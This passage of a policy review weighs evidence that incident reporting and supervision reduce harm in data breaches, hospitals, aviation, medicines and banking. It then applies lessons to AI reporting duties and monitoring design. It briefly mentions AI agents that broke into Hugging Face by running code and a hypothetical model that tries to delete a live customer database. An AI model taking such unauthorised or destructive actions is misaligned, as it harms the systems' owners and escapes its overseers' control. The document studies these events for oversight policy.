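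### Other researchers found no effect

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied the same wave of laws and found no significant fall in the number of breaches or exposed records. Identity theft fell significantly between 2005 and 2010 but showed no significant change over the whole period from 2005 to 2019.

A count of known breaches is hard to use here because notification laws bring breaches to light. Vaaler and Greenwood tried to correct for this by leaving out breaches that entered their database through attorneys general, and still found no effect. They describe the result as a precise zero, but their estimate for the number of breaches is not very precise. The central estimate is a fall of about 4%, and the statistics they report imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 21%. A fall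 of 10%, similar to Kesari's results for identity theft, is well within that range.

The two studies also address different questions. A law could leave the number of breaches unchanged and still reduce identity theft, if victims or regulators act before criminals use the data. But Vaaler and Greenwood's long-run result for identity theft conflicts with Kesari's estimate for notification laws in general. Kesari attributes the conflict mainly to differences in method and to the focus on particular provisions. Like Kesari, Sullivan and Maniff found in an earlier study that notifying regulators helped, but they also found that time limits and encryption rules were associated with more identity theft. Other researchers, who compared individual firms instead of state totals, did find fewer breaches after the laws.

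Two studies that disagree about much else therefore give some support to notifying a regulator, while the benefit of notifying consumers alone is doubtful. Later changes in state law could help settle the matter. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026) found that only 20 states set a numerical deadline for telling consumers. California joined them with a 30-day limit in a law passed in 2025.

### Hospitals collect reports but seldom show what changed

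Research on hospital reporting covers far more incidents but has weaker comparisons. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed the available studies in *How effective are incident-reporting systems for improving patient safety?* They found that reporting had improved some processes of care, but they found little evidence that it identified hazards better than other methods or improved results for patients.

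A later review, *Addressing Patient Safety Hazards Using Critical Incident Reporting in Hospitals* by Goekcimen, Schwendimann and colleagues, examined what hospitals did with the reports. It gathered 41 studies covering 479,483 reports from 212 hospitals in 17 countries. Only 15 of the studies described any action to prevent a repeat. The review also cites a Finnish study in which 2.7% of 16,019 reports had led to written recommendations.

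Even when hospitals acted, they often chose weak remedies. Goekcimen and colleagues sorted 118 actions by how much each depended on people remembering to do the right thing. They rated 27% strong, such as scanning barcodes before giving medicines, and 31% weak, such as asking one nurse to check another's pump settings.

Stein and colleagues' claim that hospital reporting works best when corrective action follows is plausible, since a report that nobody acts on is unlikely to prevent the next error. But Goekcimen and colleagues did not compare hospitals that acted on reports with hospitals that didn't. In some of the 26 studies that mentioned no corrective action, the hospitals may still have taken it.

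Continuing harm does not prove that reporting has failed. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on giving hospital staff feedback about their reports, cites a 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals in which preventable harm occurred in 7% of stays. Without reporting, the figure might have been the same or higher. A hospital group could test whether reporting with prompt feedback reduces harm by introducing the feedback on randomly chosen wards first and using patients' records to compare harm there with harm on the other wards.

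### Did crash investigations make flying safer?

Deaths per mile flown have fallen greatly since the United States created the NTSB in 1967. In *The National Transportation Safety Board* (2011), Fielding, Lo and Yang describe its recommendations as remarkably effective where regulators and industry adopted them, and propose a similar body for finance. Stein and colleagues also credit transport safety boards with sharply reducing deaths, but only in high-income countries.

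Over the same decades, airlines bought more reliable jets, trained pilots in better simulators and got more accurate weather forecasts. Richer countries could afford these improvements sooner, which might explain why boards seem to work only there. Another explanation is that boards achieve little in countries where the regulator or airlines can't pay for the recommended changes.

Researchers can't simply subtract the effect of better equipment, because some of that equipment resulted from investigations. After the TWA 514 crash in 1974, the FAA required airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are flying towards rising ground. An analysis that treated the alarm as a separate cause of safer flying would understate the investigators' contribution.

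A fairer test would compare accidents of the kinds covered by adopted NTSB recommendations with those covered by the roughly one quarter that recipients rejected or ignored. If the first group fell faster, the advice probably helped. The comparison would still be imperfect, since regulators may adopt the cheapest and most obviously useful advice first.

### Drug warnings work, sometimes with side effects of their own

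For medicines, researchers have mostly tested the steps from signal to outcome separately. Monitoring clearly leads to action. About a third of the 222 new drugs in the study described earlier had a new safety event after approval, but the median time to the first event was 4.2 years, and patients kept taking the drug without the warning until then.

Withdrawing a drug can save many lives. In January 2005, British regulators announced that they would withdraw co-proxamol, a painkiller that was often fatal in overdose. Hawton and colleagues (2012) estimated that England and Wales had about 600 fewer deaths from co-proxamol poisoning between 2005 and 2010 than expected from the earlier trend. The study had no comparison country, but the fall was large, and deaths from other painkillers changed little.

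The effects of warnings are less predictable. In 2003 and 2004, the FDA warned that antidepressants could increase suicidal thoughts in young people. Lu and colleagues (2014) found that, among adolescents in 11 American health plans, antidepressant use was 31% below its earlier trend by the second year after the warnings. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, used in the study as a sign of suicide attempts, were 22% above their earlier trend, but completed suicides did not change. Some adolescents may have gone without treatment they needed, though critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts.

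A warning about a chatbot could have a similar effect if it drove distressed people away from a service that helped them, or towards a worse one. An evaluation should therefore measure users' health as well as their use of the product.

### Closer supervision makes banks safer

Bank supervision has some of the better natural experiments. Each regional Federal Reserve Bank gives the largest banks in its district extra attention, so a medium-sized bank gets more examiner time in a district of small banks than it would in the New York district. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared banks of similar size that ranked differently within their districts. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or making less profit.

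Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a case in which an office move weakened supervision. In 1983, a federal agency that supervised savings institutions moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and many examiners left instead of moving. They found that institutions in that region then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere and were more likely to fail. The region included Texas, which had an oil and property slump in the 1980s, so they had to separate the effect of weak supervision from that of a weak economy.

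These results describe average effects, and an individual bank can still fail under close supervision, as SVB did. Crises are too rare for anyone to show directly that stress tests prevent them. Cortés and colleagues (2020) found that the banks most affected by American stress tests moved small-business lending away from riskier areas, but smaller banks outside the tests took over some of that lending. Supervising only the largest AI developers could similarly send their riskiest customers to smaller companies or open-weight models.

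Inspection and supervision did better in these studies than reporting systems did. One likely reason is that inspectors can order a repair, while a report helps only if someone else reads it and acts. But part of the difference may come from how harm was measured, because insurance claims and bank accounts give researchers independent measures that many hospital studies lacked.

### How to test an AI reporting duty

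Reporting duties for AI are too new to have much of a record, and even California's took effect only in January 2026, so the case for them still depends on other industries. Wei and Heim examined nine industries and found that eight had gone beyond independent incident databases to other reporting systems. This shows that governments thought such systems worth having, but it is weaker evidence than a measured fall in harm.

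Comparing American states, as Kesari did, would not work for the largest developers. They offer much the same models nationwide, so a safeguard added because of California's law also protects people in Texas. There are also too few developers to compare those a law covers with those it doesn't. If a law covered one developer out of ten, that developer would have a one in ten chance of improving the most by luck alone.

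More companies build products on AI models than develop the models themselves. The EU's duties for high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, will begin to apply in December 2027. Before then, researchers could start sending pairs of invented CVs, identical except for the applicant's name, to recruitment tools sold in the EU and to others sold only elsewhere. If the average gap between the paired scores fell from 6 points to 3 in the EU and from 6 to 5 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the duties would be a reduction of 2 points. Researchers would be able to detect bias this way even if nobody had reported it.

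This study would measure the effect of the EU rules as a whole, because the reporting duty takes effect alongside requirements on data and human oversight. To isolate the effect of checking companies' reports, regulators could copy California's lottery and inspect the incident records of a random half of the providers. If 20% of uninspected products failed a later test and inspections cut this to 10%, the study would need about 200 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

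Because few companies develop general-purpose models, researchers could compare kinds of incident instead of companies. If a new law made break-ins by agents reportable but left out defamatory answers, an independent institute could test each major model for both before and after the law took effect. If break-ins fell more than defamatory answers did, that would suggest the reporting duty had worked. But developers might have moved staff away from the problems they didn't have to report, so the institute would also need to check whether defamation had become worse.

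## Studies that compare industries, and the data points they propose for AI

Few good tests exist of whether monitoring works, so researchers who advise governments on AI have mostly compared how other industries organise it. These comparisons can show which designs exist, who runs them and which features tend to appear together. But because the researchers study rules and reporting forms rather than injuries before and after a design is introduced, they can't tell how much harm the design prevents.

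Wei and Heim compared the designs of reporting systems, and state that they did not fully weigh the costs and benefits of having one. Later papers sometimes overlook this limit. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, write that incident monitoring has improved safety in aviation, nuclear power, drug safety and healthcare, and cite Wei and Heim among their evidence.

### How the researchers chose their cases

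Wei and Heim took 22 candidate industries from 11 articles on safety. They kept an industry if its reporting systems were well documented in sources open to outsiders, at least two kinds of people or organisations submitted reports, and the systems did not mainly serve emergency response. Nine American industries met these criteria: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. Financial services did not meet them, so the study leaves out the industry with the most experience of customers who deliberately hide what they are doing.

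They then classified 28 reporting systems from seven of the nine industries, leaving out hospitals and workplaces because reporting there was too decentralised to classify in the same way. Half of the 28 systems come from aviation and medicines.

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and used them to recommend five features, such as clear definitions of reportable events and legal protection for people who report. They then looked for these features in 11 existing systems. This comparison shows that the features are practical but doesn't test them against alternatives. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, so the similar advice in the two documents is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams.

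### Nine data points that governments could request

In a 2024 position paper, Stein and colleagues made an early proposal to borrow particular data points from other industries. The paper does not survey those industries systematically. It lists nine items that governments could start requesting from AI companies. Most of these items have a precedent elsewhere. Hosts usually hold the first four, and application providers the next three. The last column of the table adds what was available in late 2026.

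| Data point | Precedent | Stated drawback | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of use | The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million EU users | Coarse, and a survey may be enough | OpenAI reports more than a billion users; the EU's Code of Practice sets no standard measure |
| Use by sector | US Census Bureau survey of businesses' AI use | May show competitors gaps in the market | OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures by kind of work |
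| Use by location | Regional statistics on digital inclusion | May show competitors gaps in the market | OpenAI publishes some figures by country, mostly shares and rankings |
| Host downtime | Britain's financial regulator monitors payment firms' availability | Competition already rewards reliability | Companies run public status pages; EU financial firms must report major outages of critical services |
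| Intended use of a request | FDA monitoring of drug use | May show competitors gaps in the market | OpenAI and Anthropic publish shares of conversations |
| Use of tools, such as a web browser | None | May reveal trade secrets | The UK AI Security Institute has estimated it from downloads |
| Anonymised chat logs, with consent | Britain's statistics office receives anonymised payment data | Privacy; people who know they are sharing may differ from other users | Researchers have public collections such as WildChat |
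| Misuse, such as refused requests and closed accounts | Digital Services Act reports on content moderation | Companies may look less hard; attackers may learn from the data | Some companies publish figures, using their own definitions |
| Incidents | Reporting systems in many industries | Cost, and difficulty in defining an incident | The EU and California require reports of some serious incidents |

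Of the nine items, AI laws in the EU and California set reporting deadlines only for incidents. Companies largely choose what to publish about the other eight. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index in which 14 developers scored an average of 15% for openness about how people use their models and what effects that use has, the lowest score for any area. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much more, but each in its own format. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that distribute models should regularly publish counts of downloads, queries or users. These counts would also cover open-weight models, whose developers often can't track use themselves.

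The main idea in Stein and colleagues' paper is to link the data points. Suppose usage figures show that 60% of large employers in a country rank CVs with the same model, and a few applicants report that it marked them down because of their names. Either piece of information might not seem urgent alone, but together they suggest that one fault could affect most large employers at once, and the regulator would know which model to test.

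Stein and colleagues advise governments to request one item of data first, analyse it, and use what they learn to decide what to request next. Voluntary requests are quicker than a new law, but most of the data will come from the most cooperative companies, which may not be typical.

### Where the precedents are weak

Payment downtime is a poor analogy for most AI harm. A payment outage directly harms people by leaving them unable to buy food or pay rent, whereas a chatbot can recommend the wrong dose while it is working normally. Downtime matters more where other services depend on the model, but even then a monthly total doesn't show how serious the outages were. A host that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month. If a hospital relies on the model to sort urgent referrals, losing it for those 43 minutes could be far worse at noon than at 3 a.m. A regulator would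 learn more from a list of the critical services that rely on each host.

The precedent for sharing chat logs better supports sharing user counts. Stein and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that the statistics office receives payment data as aggregates. Sending payment totals is much more like reporting the number of users than handing over their conversations.

Drug use is also easier to classify than AI use. A pharmacist records a named product, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether 400 milligrams is too much could be a nurse, a worried parent or a novelist. The AI company has to guess the purpose, usually with another AI model.

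Misuse statistics can make a weaker safeguard look like an improvement. Suppose users send a million malicious requests a month, and an update lowers the share the model refuses from 90% to 60%. Reported refusals fall from 900,000 to 600,000, which might suggest less misuse, but the number of malicious requests that get through rises from 100,000 to 400,000. A regulator would need to send the same test requests before and after the update to learn whether the users or the safeguard had changed.

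Tool use is worth including even though it has no precedent in the table, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so by running code. Nobody has settled what to count. Counting actions would make an agent that runs 10,000 web searches look a thousand times as risky as one that makes ten bank transfers. It would be more useful to record how often an agent could change something outside the conversation, whether anyone could undo the change, and whether a person approved it first. Banks already limit which employees can approve a payment and for how much, which is perhaps the closest precedent.

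### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven features. The last column gives an example of what each would decide for AI.

| Feature | Options | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Is the aim to fix agents' faults or to penalise the company? |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Does a harmed job applicant write to the employer or a regulator? |
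| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Does the system accept reports of discrimination? |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Must a company report an agent that a safeguard stopped? |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Can a developer stay out? |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Who learns which engineer made the mistake? |
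| What follows | Sharing, publication, investigation or regulatory action | Do other developers hear about the fault? |

The list is useful because many proposals leave out basic decisions. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 academic and policy papers that discussed AI incident reporting, and only three covered all seven features. Twenty-one did not mention anonymity, and 18 did not specify whether reporting would be compulsory. Most of the review dates from 2023 and early 2024, so newer proposals may be more complete.

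The four stages of risk also help decide who should report. An AI model that can delete databases is a hazard. Giving it access to a live customer database creates a hazardous situation. If the model tries to delete the database and a permission setting stops it, the company has had a near miss, and if the deletion succeeds, there is harm. A specialist tester can find the hazard before release, but a customer will probably notice only the missing database. A form written for customers would therefore be a poor way to collect testers' findings.

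Wei and Heim's best-known finding is that few systems are designed for both learning and accountability. Their classification can't show this by itself, because it assigns every system to one goal or the other. They acknowledge that real systems may mix the two, and they take the finding from earlier research, including World Health Organization guidance. The underlying argument, that people are less candid when they fear punishment, is still persuasive.

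Under this classification, six of the seven aviation systems are meant for learning, compared with one of the seven for medicines and medical devices. Some of the disagreement over whether AI should copy aviation or drug regulation is therefore about what reporting is for.

### Start with a narrow duty

Gailmard and colleagues want mandatory reporting to start with a few severe, closely defined events, partly because regulators have little capacity. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. An office of that size could not investigate thousands of vague reports.

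Clear definitions also leave companies less room to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers responded to unclear rules on safety defects by denying that defects existed or were related to safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problem it had disputed.

Lawmakers could widen a narrow reporting duty as evidence comes in. Gailmard and colleagues point out that California has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric data. They suggest that AI laws include regular reviews or expiry dates, or let an agency update the list of reportable events.

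A rule based on severity can miss harm that is small for each person but widespread. For example, a duty to report deaths would not cover a model that unfairly marks down 100,000 job applicants. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that their focus could draw resources away from existing problems such as bias. They also note that people can report only events they recognise, so the voluntary part of their system would not close this gap.

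Bommasani and colleagues recommend a similar mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting. They would also consider exempting a developer from compulsory reports if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This suggestion is more doubtful because, although the exemption would encourage testing, it would remove reports of the harms that the tests had missed.

### Different industries for different tasks

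Ansari compares three industries with the monitoring of AI in use and assigns each a different role.

| Industry | What it monitors | Who collects the information | Lesson for AI | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Individual transactions | Banks and money-transfer firms | Companies can check customers at scale, but thresholds need updating and evasion crosses borders | National rules; cloud platforms |
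| Medicines | The product as people actually use it | The regulator | The system must find a few severe cases among many minor ones | Agreements between countries on AI capabilities |
| Aviation | Flights and incidents | Independent investigators | Keep reporting apart from liability, and investigators apart from regulators and airlines | Incident reporting of any kind |

Ansari concludes that none of the three industries matches AI completely. An international system can take decades to build. In finance, the rules against money laundering developed over thirty years and now involve more than 200 jurisdictions, but criminals still exploit the gaps between them.

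Medicines are a less convincing match for international agreements. Drug regulators share reports and formats across borders, but each can order a new warning in its own country without a treaty. A national AI regulator could use the same methods on its own.

Ansari's choice of analogies is also one author's judgement. A second person rated the readiness of seven of the paper's twenty technical mechanisms and gave five the same rating as Ansari, but did not assess which industry AI resembles.

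### Where the studies disagree

Nearly all these authors want compulsory reports of the worst events, voluntary reports of others, and someone with a duty to act on both. They differ on how many reporting systems are needed. Wei and Heim think learning and accountability may need separate systems, and that different groups of reporters may need their own channels. Bommasani and colleagues want to consolidate reports so that people don't tire of sending them to several places. Gailmard and colleagues would extend existing systems where possible, so that a fault in an AI medical device is reported to the FDA, with a central office or joint team to coordinate.

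Without coordination, agencies can duplicate each other's reporting requirements. In American cybersecurity, according to Wei and Heim, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 requirements between them, some of which were duplicates. As a workable compromise, they describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the right agency. An AI centre could do the same, but it would have to tell people who will see their names before they write a report. An engineer who reported her own error in confidence would feel betrayed if the centre forwarded it to the office that issues fines.

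People may never report a problem to the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. For AI, the application provider is usually closest to the user. Requiring application providers to pass serious complaints to the developer and the regulator might therefore produce more reports than a new government website.

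The authors also differ on whether a regulator or a neutral body should receive reports. Wei and Heim favour a neutral body when the purpose is learning, partly because people trust NASA's reporting scheme for pilots and partly because a regulator may not want reports that reflect badly on its own work. Gailmard and colleagues put more weight on getting reports to agencies that can act, and would use legal protection to encourage candour. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report.

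The evidence does not settle how much it matters which organisation receives reports. NASA also runs the railway scheme, which attracted few companies. The FAA, a regulator, runs three of the aviation systems that Wei and Heim classify as aimed at learning. Reporters' confidence that they will be protected may matter more.

### The case against borrowing from other industries

Researchers who study well-documented systems will mostly find ones that lasted. If eight out of ten successful reporting schemes promised confidentiality, that would not show that confidentiality helped them succeed, because eight out of ten failed schemes might have promised it too. Wei and Heim include the troubled railway scheme, but a scheme that closed after a year may have left too little documentation to meet their criteria. A collection of abandoned schemes, chosen by the same rules, would be a valuable addition.

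Comparisons can also describe an industry's rules but miss its practice. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper arguing for independent oversight of AI, presents aviation as an industry that does not let manufacturers vouch for their own products. But the FAA had delegated much of the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. That history supports independent checks, but it also shows that requiring them may not be enough.

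A deeper objection is that AI has no single purpose and no agreed list of failures. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which draws on medical trials and aviation, concedes that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the goal of a medical trial or whether a plane is airworthy. Without shared categories, reports are hard to analyse. Sidhu and colleagues note that aviation and shipping have methods for forecasting incidents from past data, while analysis of AI incidents is at an early stage and has mostly focused on causes and general patterns.

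Pesticide regulation offers a partial model for monitoring harms that appear in many settings. Pesticides can harm farm workers, people who eat the crops and the environment, often far from where they were sprayed. Wei and Heim describe a network of reporters that includes workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments. Regulators began without a single form that suited everybody. AI regulators could likewise begin with uses that already have an expert authority, such as medicine or recruitment, and add others later.

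Other industries offer plenty of precedent for reporting that a machine injured someone, but much less for reporting that it violated someone's rights, for example by discriminating against them. Most of the systems that Wei and Heim classified don't accept reports of both safety and rights incidents, perhaps because people, not machines, used to commit most rights violations.

Deliberate misuse weakens the comparison with aviation in particular. Criminals can read a report on how an AI company catches fraudsters and adapt, whereas hazards such as wind don't change in response to published safety information. Banks and cybersecurity teams deal with adaptive opponents every day. Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it only after the maker has had time to fix it. This practice helps less with AI, because a model's failures are partly random and,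 as Wei and Heim point out, harder to repair than ordinary software flaws. An AI regulator might have to keep some details confidential for much longer, and warn other developers without telling the public how the attack worked.

Finally, models change faster than most reporting cycles. If a model changed as often as "deepseek-chat", a half-yearly report would combine data from about three releases, and its averages might not accurately describe any of them. Other industries also use faster methods. Gailmard and colleagues describe an American rule that gave developers of automated driving systems one day to report crashes, and a vaccine monitoring programme that analyses its data as they come in.

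Abraham and colleagues suggest that regulators use evidence to decide when to look more closely. If a type of incident went from rare to rapidly spreading, a regulator could order an audit or ask for more frequent reports. Their own study of driverless cars suggests that news articles would be a poor trigger, so regulators would need figures on use and compulsory reports that name the model version.
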